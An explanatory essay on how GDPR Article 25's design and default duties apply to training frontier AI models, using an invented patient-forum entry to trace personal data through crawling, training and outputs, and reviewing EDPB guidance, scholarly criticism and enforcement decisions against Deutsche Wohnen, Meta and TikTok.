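# GDPR Article 25 as a Model for Data-Protection Duties in Frontier AI Training

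## What the GDPR protects and how a frontier model is trained

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data. It replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. Most of its rules govern what organisations may do with information about people. Article 25 requires an organisation to build data protection into its processing from the planning stage and maintain it while the processing runs (the design duty), and to use by default only the personal data that each purpose needs (the default duty). Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, train those models on text from much of the public web, which contains information about many people. Whether Article 25 is a workable pattern for rules on such training depends on what the law protects and on what physically happens to a person's data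 while a developer makes a model.

Anna Berg is an invented person whose data we can follow. She appears on a public patient forum, in a list of members willing to talk to the newly diagnosed. Her entry gives her name, her phone number (555 0142) and her diagnosis, multiple sclerosis. The page doesn't show whether Anna wrote the entry herself or a moderator added it.

### The vocabulary of the GDPR

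Article 4 of the GDPR, which Luxembourg's data protection authority (the CNPD) publishes in *Chapter I*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identified indirectly, so Anna's line would still be personal data without her name, as long as the phone number leads to her. It is personal data even though the forum is public. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of a training text for data protection professionals, points out that a false statement about an identifiable person is also personal data, and that its falsity breaches the accuracy rule. Processing means any operation on personal data, from collection and storage to use, disclosure and erasure, so a developer processes Anna's data when it copies her page and again when it deletes the copy.

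The controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. According to *Designing and Developing AI Technologies*, another chapter of the same training text, an AI developer's role depends on its discretion, so one that trains a model to a client's detailed instructions may be only a processor, while one that chooses the data and methods itself is a controller. Frontier developers are plainly controllers during training. The roles can change after that. If an insurer runs a customer-service assistant on a rented model, the insurer decides what the assistant is for, and the developer that hosts the model may be the insurer's processor. The Regulation also covers a controller outside the Union when its processing relates to offering services to people in the Union, which matters because many frontier developers are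 American or Chinese.

Under Article 6, every controller needs one of six legal bases, which the CNPD's *Chapter II* sets out: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies* argues that the narrow reading of "necessary" in data protection law leaves only consent and legitimate interest for large-scale AI processing. To get consent for training on web text, the developer would have to find Anna and millions of others and explain to each of them specifically what it meant to do. That leaves legitimate interest, under which the controller must weigh its own interests against the rights of the people concerned.

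Anna's diagnosis raises a further difficulty because health data are special category data, as are data on ethnicity, beliefs, sexuality and a few similar matters. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. The most relevant exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". A developer can at least argue that this exception applies if Anna typed the line herself, but not if a moderator did. A program that copies billions of pages cannot tell who typed it.

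Article 5 sets out the principles that all processing must meet:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs a legal basis, and must deal fairly and openly with the person.
- Purpose limitation: it collects data for specified purposes and does not reuse them for incompatible ones.
- Data minimisation: it uses no more data than the purpose needs.
- Accuracy: it takes every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data.
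- Storage limitation: it keeps data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs.
- Integrity and confidentiality: it protects data against misuse, loss and damage.
- Accountability: it answers for all of the above and must be able to prove compliance.

Each member state has at least one supervisory authority, an independent regulator such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) or Italy's Garante. According to the CNPD's *Chapter VI*, it can demand information, carry out audits, obtain access to all the personal data it needs for its work, order changes or erasure, ban processing and impose fines. For a company active in several countries, the authority where it has its main EU establishment acts as lead authority and is its only point of contact for cross-border cases. A developer with no establishment in the Union has no lead authority, so any member state's authority may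 act against it in that state.

According to Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI, the national authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) together with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPB's *Tasks and duties* lists guidelines, opinions, and decisions that bind the authorities when they cannot agree on a cross-border case.

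### Where the design duty comes from

Ann Cavoukian worked in the 1990s at the office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Canada, and became Commissioner in 1997. She urged organisations to build privacy into their systems from the outset, since adding it later meant expensive retrofits. In 1995 her office and the Dutch data protection authority published a report on "privacy-enhancing technologies" for the designers of information systems. Two years later her office helped create a system of anonymous accounts for Highway 407, an electronic toll road that billed drivers automatically. Cavoukian writes in *Privacy by Design* that she developed the term in that decade. Dewitte, in *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* (2023), instead traces the term to Peter Hope-Tindall in 1998 and the technical work behind it to the cryptographer David Chaum in the early 1980s,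 but credits Cavoukian with making the idea popular in 2009 through seven "foundational principles". The default duty developed from one of these principles, which, according to the EDPS's *Preliminary Opinion on privacy by design* (2018), required that a person who does nothing should still keep their privacy.

European law took up the idea slowly. Recital 46 of the 1995 Directive (a recital is a non-binding passage of the preamble) called for protective measures both when a system is designed and while it operates, but mainly for security. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, observes that every measure in the binding text, Article 17, concerned information security. A company could therefore comply while keeping a needlessly large database, as long as it secured the data well. In their reply to the Commission's consultation on reform, the EU's data protection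 authorities wrote that these provisions had not been enough, and asked for a design duty that would bind designers and producers of technology as well as controllers. The legislature adopted the duty but left out designers and producers, which the EDPS calls a serious limitation. This limitation is less serious in AI training than elsewhere. Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023), in *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, note that a company that later acts as a processor may well be a controller while it develops its product. A frontier developer is in that position because it designs the training and decides what data go into it.

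### From web page to model

Training begins with crawling. A program called a crawler fetches a page, stores a copy, follows the links on it and repeats the process across billions of addresses. Developers run their own crawlers and also use public collections, such as the copies of large parts of the web published by the non-profit Common Crawl. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* describes the resulting datasets as often including almost everything publicly available online in a given language. After this step, Anna's line exists both on the forum and in a file on the developer's servers, and correcting it on the forum does not change the copy.

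Next, the developer uses software to filter the pages. It strips out menus and page code, sorts pages by language and discards spam, gibberish and other unwanted text. Many of these filters work on whole pages, and a page like Anna's forum, with its careful sentences about symptoms and treatment, would typically pass. The developer can also search for patterns such as phone numbers and mask them, which would remove 555 0142 but leave Anna's name beside her diagnosis. The rest of this example assumes that the developer masks nothing.

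Deduplication removes repeated text. A program finds exact copies by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document and comparing the fingerprints. It finds near copies by measuring how many short sequences of words two documents share. If another site has mirrored the whole forum, the developer will probably keep only one version, but if someone has pasted just the contact list into a long page, the two pages may differ enough that the developer keeps both. The text that remains after these steps is the corpus, the stored collection on which the developer trains the model.

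Before training, a program cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. "Anna" may be a single token, while "sclerosis" may take two or three. Anyone who has the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into the text, including Anna's name, so this step does not protect privacy. It also does not meet Article 4's definition of pseudonymisation, which requires that no one can attribute the data to a person without additional information held separately.

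Then comes pretraining, by far the largest part of the computation in many projects. The model at this point is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes a run of tokens as input and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program compares this prediction with the token that does come next in the corpus and computes a penalty, the loss:

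loss = −ln p(next token | preceding tokens)

Suppose the input is Anna's line up to the middle of her phone number, and the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 1,000. The loss is then ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With a probability of one half it would have been about 0.7. The program works out, for each weight, how the loss would respond to a small change in it, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

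new weight = old weight − η × (rate of change of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. For each step, the program averages the loss over a batch that may hold millions of tokens, of which Anna's line supplies perhaps twenty. Her line slightly changes a great many weights at once, but its effect is mixed with those of the recipes, court judgments and computer code in the same batch. Later batches change the same weights again, and nobody records which part of any weight came from her.

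Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more selective body of material, such as model answers to questions, human ratings of competing answers, or tasks with a checkable result. It turns a predictor of web text into an assistant. The developer may also train the model to decline questions about private individuals. This changes what the model tends to produce but does not necessarily undo the effect of Anna's line on the weights. Fine-tuning can also introduce new personal data. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* explains that a company that fine-tunes a model on old exchanges with its customers needs their consent or another adequate ground for the new use.

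In deployment, the developer copies the finished weights to its servers and lets people use the model through a chat service or their own software. The weights ordinarily stay fixed after that. The model produces an answer one token at a time, choosing each token according to the probabilities it has computed. Someone who asks about Anna Berg may get a refusal, a plausible account of a different Anna Berg, a wrong diagnosis attached to the right woman, or, if the model has memorised the line, her actual phone number. Many assistants also search the web while they answer. The system may then add text from the forum to the model's input, so her details could appear even if no developer had ever trained on her page.

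### Corpus, weights and outputs

Anna's data may therefore end up in very different forms in the corpus, the weights and the outputs. In the corpus, they are a line in a file. An engineer can search for "Anna Berg", count the copies, correct her phone number or delete the line, and then show that the line is gone. The weights are billions of numbers, none of which is Anna's, and searching them for her name will find nothing even if the model can produce her phone number on request. An engineer can learn what the weights hold about her only indirectly, by querying the model or analysing its internal workings. An output is ordinary text that anyone can read, but it exists only once somebody prompts the model. A differently worded prompt may produce a different answer, so ten prompts that fail to produce the phone number do not prove that an eleventh will fail.

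Changing one of these forms does not change the others. If the developer deletes Anna's line from the corpus after training, the weights stay the same. An output filter that blocks her name changes neither the corpus nor the weights.

Developers often keep the training corpus after a model is trained. They need it to train the next model, to trace faults to their source, and to check whether test questions had already appeared in the training text. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI still had its training datasets and gave the newspaper's lawyers access to search them for the paper's articles. An authority can use its power of access under Article 58 to search a corpus for Anna's name in the same way. The common claim that AI models "do not retain" their training data is therefore often wrong about the developer. It is roughly right about the weights in one respect,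 since they are not an archive that someone can open and read, though models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word. An authority that obtained the weights would have a very large file of numbers and would still need another way to learn whether Anna's phone number can come out of the model.

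## What Article 25 requires, phrase by phrase

The first paragraph of Article 25 in the European Union's consolidated text of the GDPR sets out the design duty. The controller must implement "appropriate technical and organisational measures" both when it determines the means of processing and during the processing itself. These measures must put the data protection principles into practice "in an effective manner" and build in the safeguards needed to meet the Regulation's requirements and protect people's rights. In choosing them, the controller must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people. The paragraph gives pseudonymisation as an example of a measure and data minimisation as an example of a principle.

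Most of the detail comes from the EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). The guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that adopted them also enforce the article. The EDPB's *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), a short summary written largely for small businesses, restates them in plainer and sometimes blunter language.

### Who must act, and when

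The duty binds every controller, whatever its size. According to Bygrave, the European Parliament wanted to bind processors as well, but the Commission and the Council did not. The final text applies to processors only indirectly, through Article 28, which allows a controller to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of proper measures. The controller is also responsible for what its processors and their subcontractors do. A developer that pays an outside company to rate model answers therefore has to check, and keep checking, how that company handles any personal data in them.

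The EDPB reads the "time of the determination of the means" as the whole period in which the controller is deciding how the processing will work. The means include everything from the architecture of a system to the layout of a page, and the period includes the purchase of software. The controller must be able to show that it assessed all of these choices. In model training, these choices would include which sites the crawler may visit, which filters the developer applies, how often the training program goes over the same text and when the developer deletes the raw crawl. The developer can settle all of this before Anna's line affects any weights. The EDPB's practical argument for acting early is that later changes are difficult and expensive. The argument is stronger for a model, because correcting the corpus after training does not change the weights.

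Once processing has begun, the controller must keep its measures working, reassess the risks and follow developments in technology. This applies even to systems that predate the GDPR. If such a system does not comply and the controller cannot change it, the EDPB says the controller may no longer use it to process personal data. A company can usually rewrite a faulty customer database, but it might have to retrain a finished model. How far the rule applies to finished models depends on whether their weights count as personal data, which is disputed.

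### Measures that are appropriate and effective

The EDPB interprets "measure" broadly, with examples ranging from advanced technical solutions to basic staff training. They include malware detection and contract terms that oblige a processor to minimise data. A measure is "appropriate" if it suits its purpose, which is to make the data protection principles work. Appropriateness therefore depends largely on effectiveness, which the EDPB treats as the core of the design duty.

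The article prescribes no particular measure, since the same measure may work in one setting and fail in another. But the controller must be able to demonstrate that the measure it chooses works. Under Recital 74, the controller should also be able to demonstrate "the effectiveness of the measures" (European Union, 2016). The EDPB suggests doing this with key performance indicators, such as the rate of false negatives, a fall in complaints, the time taken to answer people's requests, or an expert's assessment.

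Suppose a developer uses a filter to mask phone numbers in its corpus. Staff mark every phone number in a random sample of pages and find 2,000, of which the filter has masked 1,940. The false-negative rate is 60 in 2,000, or 3%. If the whole corpus originally contained 50 million phone numbers, about 1.5 million would remain unmasked. An authority would want to see both the rate and the number remaining, because a low rate can still leave many phone numbers in a large corpus. The authority could also repeat the test on a fresh sample of the corpus, but nobody can sample the model's weights in this way.

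The EDPB also allows controllers to replace indicators with a reasoned explanation of why they consider their measures effective. This is a large concession where effectiveness is hard to measure. A developer that did not know what its model had retained could still write a plausible explanation of why its filters should have been enough, and an authority would have little to check it against.

### The factors a controller must weigh

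The "state of the art" requires a controller to keep up with technical progress. A company can fall out of compliance without changing anything if better protection comes onto the market. To define the term, the EDPB refers to a 1978 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. On the scale drawn from that decision, the state of the art lies above the generally accepted rules of a technical field and below the frontier of scientific research. It is the most effective technology for the purpose already on the market. A developer therefore cannot defend a weak measure by showing that its competitors use the same one, and an authority cannot demand a method that exists only in a research paper.

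This scale is hard to apply to frontier AI. Only a few companies train such models, and they do not publish all their methods, so a regulator may not know what is already in use. Differential privacy is a candidate for the state of the art in training, but its place on the scale depends on how well it works for very large models. Recognised standards can help identify the state of the art. Dewitte points to EN 17529, a 2022 European standard that sets requirements for building data protection into products and services early in their development. Conforming to a standard does not amount to complying with the GDPR, as Michelakaki and Barros Vale note of ISO 31700, a similar international standard.

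Cost includes staff time as well as money. The EDPB allows a controller to choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but not to breach the data-protection principles because compliance is expensive. In its summary, the EDPB says that cost is "never an excuse to forgo effective protection". Article 25 itself requires the controller to take cost into account and does not specify a point at which cost stops counting. Bygrave records that Parliament's draft left cost out and that the Commission and the Council kept it in, which gives a developer some ground for arguing that cost should carry more weight than the EDPB allows. This matters a great deal for AI because the surest remedy for a fault in the data may be a new training run.

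The nature of the processing means its inherent characteristics. The EDPB's examples include special category data, unpredictable processing and people having difficulty exercising their rights, and training on Anna's line arguably has all of these. Scope means size and range, and both are close to the maximum for a crawl of the public web. Context means the circumstances that shape what people expect. Anna wrote her entry for newly diagnosed patients, and a reader of the forum would hardly expect it to help train a commercial model. Purpose means the aim of the processing, which is hard to assess for a general-purpose model because its developer does not know most of the ways people will use it.

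The controller must estimate the likelihood and severity of risks to people. Recital 75 lists discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation among the possible harms, and large numbers of affected people as a risk factor. If a corpus holds a million entries like Anna's phone number, and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever giving out each one, the developer should expect about a hundred disclosures. The EDPB lets controllers start from standard lists of risks and safeguards, but requires them to assess each processing activity individually.

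### The default duty

Under paragraph 2, the controller must ensure that by default it processes only the personal data "necessary for each specific purpose". In computing, a default is the value a setting has before anyone changes it. The EDPB uses the word more broadly, to cover any choice of processing options, even in a manual procedure. The duty can therefore cover the configuration of a crawler, even though Anna never sees its settings. Unlike a social network user, she cannot change a default she dislikes, so the crawler's defaults always apply to her.

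The duty has four dimensions. The examples in the right-hand column apply the EDPB's rules to model training.

| Dimension | Rule in the EDPB's summary | Possible application to training |
|---|---|---|
| Amount collected | Collect the minimum volume and level of detail | Keep the crawler away from contact lists |
| Extent of processing | Limit the types of operation on the data | Do not use the corpus to compile profiles of named people |
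| Storage period | Keep data no longer than the purpose needs | Set a deletion date for the raw crawl |
| Accessibility | Give access only to the few who need it | Restrict which staff can search the corpus |

For accessibility, Article 25 adds that the controller must not, by default, open personal data to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". A public chat service that can give out Anna's phone number arguably does this. The forum's earlier publication of the number does not settle the matter, because the EDPB says that a controller who takes personal data from a public source needs its own legal basis, even if the person agreed to the original publication.

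The word "necessary" is harder to apply. A model does not need Anna's phone number to learn how people write about multiple sclerosis, and it probably does not need her name. But it does need the names of politicians and scientists to answer ordinary questions about them. A filter that applied the default duty well would have to tell these cases apart across billions of pages, and a developer could reasonably disagree with an authority about which data is necessary.

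Paragraph 2 does not repeat the list of factors in paragraph 1. Bygrave infers that the default duty applies "apparently without qualification" and concerns results, while the design duty is largely about process. The EDPB, however, also applies the factors to the design of default settings. A developer that collected unnecessary phone numbers could not use the cost of filtering them out as a defence under Bygrave's reading, but under the EDPB's it could at least consider cost when choosing between filters that work.

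### Certification, impact assessments and security

Paragraph 3 allows a controller to use an approved certification as "an element to demonstrate compliance", but the certification gives no immunity. According to the EDPB, authorities must take it into account, but the controller still has to monitor and improve its processing. An assessor would look at the controller's governance, its measures and how it chose its means of processing. A certification for a training process would therefore cover how filters were chosen and tested, but would not guarantee anything about a particular answer from the model.

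Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it plans to address them. Large-scale processing of special category data always requires an assessment, and the text makes no exception for data collected unintentionally. A crawl that includes patient forums would therefore probably require one.

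As Bygrave explains, the assessment will largely determine how the factors in Article 25 apply, although the design duty exists even where the risk is too low to require an assessment. The assessment identifies the danger, for instance that the model will repeat contact details, and Article 25 requires the developer to address it effectively. If a high risk remains that the controller cannot reduce by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost, then under recital 94 the controller should consult the supervisory authority before it starts. Under Article 36 the authority then has eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it may use any of its powers, including a ban. A developer that finds the only effective safeguard too expensive should therefore consult the authority before training.

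Article 32, on security, uses much of the same wording, including the state of the art, cost and risk. Unlike Article 25, it binds processors directly, but it covers a narrower subject. Article 32 covers whether the developer protected the corpus well enough against theft, while Article 25 covers whether Anna's line should have been in the corpus at all.

### The ceiling on fines

Article 83(4) sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 25 at €10 million or, for a company, 2% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 2% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €400 million.

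The ceiling of €20 million or 4% that secondary accounts often give for Article 25 comes from Article 83(5), which covers breaches of the basic principles, of the rules on special category data and of people's rights, among others. The confusion is understandable because the same conduct can breach both Article 25 and a principle in Article 5. For example, a needlessly large corpus may violate data minimisation as well as the duty to design for it. Where a controller breaches several provisions in the same or linked processing, Article 83(3) limits the total fine to the amount for the gravest breach, so the higher ceiling can apply to the case as a whole. The higher ceiling also applies if a company defies an authority's order, including an order to correct a breach of Article 25.

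Article 25 also affects fines for breaches of other GDPR provisions. Under Article 83(2)(d), an authority setting a fine for any GDPR breach must consider how responsible the company was, given the measures it took under Articles 25 and 32.

### Producers, developers and deployers

Makers of software and devices appear only in recital 78, under which they "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account but have no obligation to do so. Bygrave observes that the Regulation seems to rely on the market instead. Controllers need technology that lets them comply, and their demand is supposed to lead producers to supply it. He doubts this will work, because there was no thriving market for such products when he wrote, controllers may lack the buying power to create one, and many powerful businesses depend on collecting data.

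This gap mostly doesn't arise in training, because a developer that chooses its own corpus and methods is a controller, even if it has no interest in Anna and would rather not have her data. It arises when another firm deploys the model.

The insurer in the earlier example runs its customer-service assistant on a hosted model. If the model's developer is the insurer's processor, Article 28 entitles the insurer to audit the developer and to obtain the information it needs to check how the developer handles its customers' data. That right covers processing on the insurer's behalf and does not obviously extend to the training corpus, which the developer assembled earlier for its own purposes. If the developer then decides to train its next model on the customers' conversations, it becomes a controller rather than a processor for that use under Article 28(10).

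If the insurer instead downloads published weights and runs them on its own servers, the developer may never process the customers' data. The developer remains a controller for the original training, but towards the insurer it is a producer, which the law encourages but does not oblige to protect data. The insurer has a full duty under Article 25 for its own processing but no control over how the model was made. The EDPB advises controllers who buy off-the-shelf software to assess its risks and switch off any function that lacks a legal basis. The insurer can switch off a web-search tool but has no equivalent way to disable a phone number that the model has memorised, though it could filter the outputs or choose another model. In its summary, the EDPB also tells controllers to demand guarantees from vendors, but this may be of limited use to a small firm dealing with one of the few frontier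 developers.

### The dispute over vagueness

Critics have argued since before the GDPR applied that Article 25 is too vague to change how anyone builds a system. Bygrave expects authorities to find it hard to impose stiff penalties for breaching such a general duty. He also thinks the engineers who are supposed to follow the legal language will struggle to decipher it. Dewitte's *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* (2024) counts Ari Waldman among the most vocal critics. Waldman calls Article 25 a "catch-all provision that has no identity of its own" and thinks only an interpretation based firmly on its purpose could rescue it. If he is right, Article 25 adds little to the rest of the GDPR, and a breach of it amounts to a breach of some other article.

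Rubinstein and Good (2020), in *The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)*, want the law to require "mature" hard privacy-enhancing technologies for data minimisation. Rubinstein's longer abstract, *The trouble with Article 25 and how to fix it*, explains that hard privacy uses cryptography to keep personal data from the controller, so that people need not trust the controller. Soft privacy assumes that the controller will get the data and offers people tools such as cookie managers and privacy dashboards. Article 25 does not specify which it requires, and Rubinstein considers its one example of a measure, pseudonymisation, a poor choice. Rubinstein and Good warn that, without a firmer technical requirement, the article will be "little more than an afterthought".

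Dewitte defends the open wording as central to a risk-based law, which sets an objective and leaves companies some discretion in how to reach it. His earlier history of the idea partly supports him, since it shows that the article referred to an existing body of engineering practice wider than any list of tools. He also collected 177 decisions applying the design duty and related provisions up to the end of 2023. That number is good evidence that authorities can enforce the article, but not that they do so consistently. Ro, in *Focus areas when implementing data protection by design and by default* (2026), still finds its implementation inconsistent. Even Bygrave concedes that the article could not reasonably contain detailed engineering guidance, and values it as a "conversation-starter" between regulators and engineers.

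For AI training, the case for open wording is strong. A list of mature tools drawn up in 2016 would probably not have addressed models that reproduce their training text, whereas the general duty covers the problem without amendment. Rubinstein and Good's remedy also fits training on web text badly, because hard privacy works by keeping data from the controller, and the developer has already copied Anna's page. But their underlying complaint still has merit. Under the present wording, the developer chooses the measure, chooses the indicator of success and makes the first judgement of the result. An authority can correct a generous judgement about the corpus by repeating the search, but it has no agreed test for the weights. The EDPB encourages industry bodies to include sector-specific guidance on Article 25 in their codes of conduct, and a code for model developers could specify such a test,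 including the prompts to try and the rate of disclosure that counts as failure.

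## How supervisory authorities have enforced Article 25

Authorities have applied Article 25 to parking meters, patient records, bank helplines and social networks without any agreed test of what makes a measure effective. The fullest account of this enforcement is Michelakaki and Barros Vale's study for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection policy non-profit. They searched for documents published before March 2023 in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and the United Kingdom, and found more than 150 authority decisions that mentioned the article. For close reading, they chose 82 authority decisions and 10 court rulings that they considered most important for their setting, legal reasoning or consequences for the parties.

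A sample chosen this way shows what authorities can do with Article 25 but not how often they do it. It doesn't show what share of investigations end in a finding of breach, and it tends to leave out routine cases and complaints that an authority closed without publishing a decision. "Most" and "often" in the study therefore refer only to the selected cases. The sample's size is also slightly uncertain, because the introduction gives 92 cases and the conclusion "over 130". For a rough sense of scale, *Deutsche Wohnen SE*, an entry in the public GDPR Enforcement Tracker database, ranks one company's penalty among 3,267 GDPR fines of all kinds by mid-2026.

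The study's country figures also need to be read with care. Italy has 17 decisions, Finland and Poland 12 each, and Ireland only 4. The fines total about €772 million. Ireland accounts for €670 million of this, or 87%, all from two fines against Meta, and only €340 million of that was for Article 25. Finland's 12 decisions came to €733,000, or about €61,000 each. Very high fines under Article 25 were rare and mostly Irish, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *New FPF Report*, a summary of the study, calls the article "a frequent source of some of the highest GDPR fines".

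### Whether harm must come first

Authorities disagree on whether an organization can breach Article 25 before anything has gone wrong. Belgium's finance ministry required citizens to open a Microsoft account before they could read tax documents online. The complainants had refused to log in, so nobody had processed their data in this way, but the Belgian authority held that Article 25 could still apply. The same authority fined a laboratory €20,000 for putting patients' test results on an unencrypted website, although the laboratory had detected no attack. Austria's authority, however, refused to act on a complaint about an insecure public repository because the complainant could not show that anyone had gained improper access to his data. Finland's authority only warned a housing company that asked its clients for health data, because the company had not yet collected any.

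The Belgian view fits the text better because the design duty begins while the controller is still choosing its means. Under the Austrian approach, Anna might have to show that a model had given out her phone number before an authority would look at how the developer built it, whereas under the Belgian approach the authority could start with the crawler's settings.

Authorities often intervene late, whatever their view of the law. Michelakaki and Barros Vale note that many of the security cases began when a company reported a breach, a newspaper wrote about a leak or someone complained. A phone number that a model has memorised leads to none of these until somebody happens to extract it and recognises it as real.

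### Companion breaches and missing measures

Authorities usually find a breach of Article 25 together with a breach of a principle in Article 5 or of the security rule in Article 32, and often do not explain how the breaches relate. Their choice to add Article 25 can look arbitrary. For example, the Belgian authority decided five cases about politicians who misused personal data for election campaigns, and found a breach of Article 25 in only one. The Brussels appeal court later overturned the €5,000 fine in that case, partly because the authority had not considered that the breaches were unintentional.

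This lends some support to Waldman's complaint that Article 25 has no identity of its own. But Ireland's DPC imposed two of the largest Article 25 penalties for breaches of that article alone, fining Meta €265 million in 2022 and €240 million in 2024.

The study's introduction describes most authorities as reluctant to name the measure that would have been enough, while its conclusion finds such reluctance in "a few cases". In 2021 Italy's Garante ordered TikTok to keep younger children off its platform and rejected both self-declared age and behavioural monitoring as checks, but did not say what kind of check would pass. The Polish authority, by contrast, told a university exactly how it should have protected its stored passwords. Authorities seem readiest to name a measure that security engineers already treat as routine. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found only one enforcement decision,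 from Norway, that applied data protection requirements to privacy-enhancing technologies. An authority that wanted to prescribe differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one item can affect a trained model, would have almost no precedent to rely on.

Decisions that approve a design can be more useful to an engineer than fines. The Danish authority accepted the software that the IT University of Copenhagen used to watch students during remote exams. The university had searched the market for the least intrusive product, recorded only while the exam was running, encrypted the recordings and kept them for 21 days.

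### An archive that could not delete

Deutsche Wohnen, a large Berlin landlord, stored tenants' documents in an archive that could not delete them. The documents included payslips, bank statements, and tax and health insurance records, some of them from former tenants. The Berlin data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) objected to the system in 2017, without success. In October 2019 it fined the company €14.5 million for breaching Article 25(1) and Article 5, according to BlnBDI's *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2026). The EDPB's *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection Imposes Fine on Real Estate Company* reports that the authority counted the deliberate setup of the archive structure against the company. In the company's favour, it had taken some first steps to fix the problem, and the authority could not prove that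 it had misused the data. The fine was about half the maximum.

The company went to court, and in 2021 the Berlin Regional Court discontinued the case on a procedural ground. A higher court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether an authority must trace a breach to a particular person before it can fine a company, and whether the company must be at fault. The reference in CJEU (2023), case C-807/21, concerned the provisions on fines, not what Article 25 requires. Pingen (2024), in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*, explains that an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach, but that anyone acting on the company's behalf may have committed it. BlnBDI says the ruling confirmed its practice of fining companies directly, while the company's lawyers, in Latham & Watkins' *Berlin Regional Court I Largely Overturns Multi-Million Euro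 GDPR Fine* (2026), stress that the Court rejected liability without fault.

For an AI developer, the part of the ruling on who committed the breach is probably the more important. Many people make decisions during a training project, and an authority does not have to identify the engineer who let Anna's page through, though it must prove at least negligence. That should not be hard if the developer knew that models can memorise their training text and did not check for memorisation.

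On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court cut the fine to €900,000, about 6% of the original, but still found against the company. Reuter (2026), in *Deutsche Wohnen kommt mit blauem Auge davon*, quotes the presiding judge as finding an intentional breach. According to BlnBDI, the court held that the company had violated data minimisation and storage limitation and could reasonably have deleted the data on time with the technology it had available. Reuter reports that the court reduced the fine because the company had hired outside auditors, consultants and IT specialists to convert its systems, the violations fell in the GDPR's introductory phase, and the authority had itself struggled to adapt to the new law and to document the state of the archive well enough for a court.

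Latham & Watkins add that the company had spent more than €4 million on the conversion by May 2018, and that tax authorities and auditors required it to keep unaltered the same documents that BlnBDI wanted deleted. The firm is hardly neutral, but the conflict it describes is real. An AI developer could face it too, since a copyright lawsuit may oblige it to preserve training data that an authority wants erased.

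The judgment is not final, and MLex's *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (2026) reports that both sides can appeal. It is unclear whether the court upheld the charge under Article 25(1). BlnBDI's account of the findings mentions only the two principles, and the court's statement, as Reuter quotes it, adds unlawful processing under Article 6 in individual cases. The court has therefore confirmed that the company was wrong to keep the data, but it may not have settled whether the company was also wrong to build an archive without a delete function, even before any document became due for deletion.

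### The Irish decisions on social networks

Facebook used to let anyone look up a user by entering a phone number or email address. Scrapers exploited this by trying random numbers and recording the matches, and a dataset covering about 533 million users later appeared online. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset* covers the search tools as they worked between May 2018 and September 2019. According to Michelakaki and Barros Vale, users were searchable by default, even by numbers they had supplied only to secure their login. Meta replied that it followed industry best practice by limiting the rate of searches and having a team working against scraping. The DPC did not accept this and suggested that Meta could have returned a selection of near matches instead of the exact profile, and detected automated searches. In November 2022, the DPC fined Meta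 €150 million under Article 25(1) and €115 million under Article 25(2), and ordered it to make specified changes by a deadline.

Two months earlier, the DPC had fined Meta €405 million over its handling of children's data on Instagram. Children could switch to business accounts, which required them to publish contact details until 2019, and their accounts were public by default. Meta had restricted direct messages to minors, but the DPC considered that this addressed problems only after they arose and did not stop strangers from obtaining the contact details. It also held that Article 25 covers potential harm, so it did not need to show that a stranger had harmed a particular child. Three of the ten fines, totalling €75 million, were for breaches of Article 25. The DPC again ordered changes, and Meta said it would appeal.

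In September 2023 the DPC fined TikTok €345 million, mainly because the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 were public by default in the second half of 2020. A "family pairing" feature also let adults link their accounts to a child's without proving that they were a parent or guardian. The DPC gave TikTok three months to comply, and TikTok challenged the decision in court. The authorities had also disagreed about whether TikTok's age checks met Article 25(1). The EDPB, which settled the dispute, had serious doubts about the checks but concluded that it knew too little about the state of the art to find a breach. The authorities could condemn the default setting because anyone could inspect it, but judging the age checks required knowing how well they worked and what else was available.

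The last of the four decisions concerned a security flaw involving Facebook's tokens, coded identifiers that control which parts of the site and whose data a user can reach. Facebook's "View As" feature shows how a page looks to another user. When someone used it with a birthday greeting tool and a video uploader that Meta introduced in 2017, the uploader generated a token with full access to that other user's profile. In September 2018 attackers used scripts to exploit the flaw from account to account, gaining access to about 29 million accounts, 3 million of them in the EU and EEA. The Irish Data Protection Commission pointed out that such profiles often contain information on religion, politics or sexual orientation.

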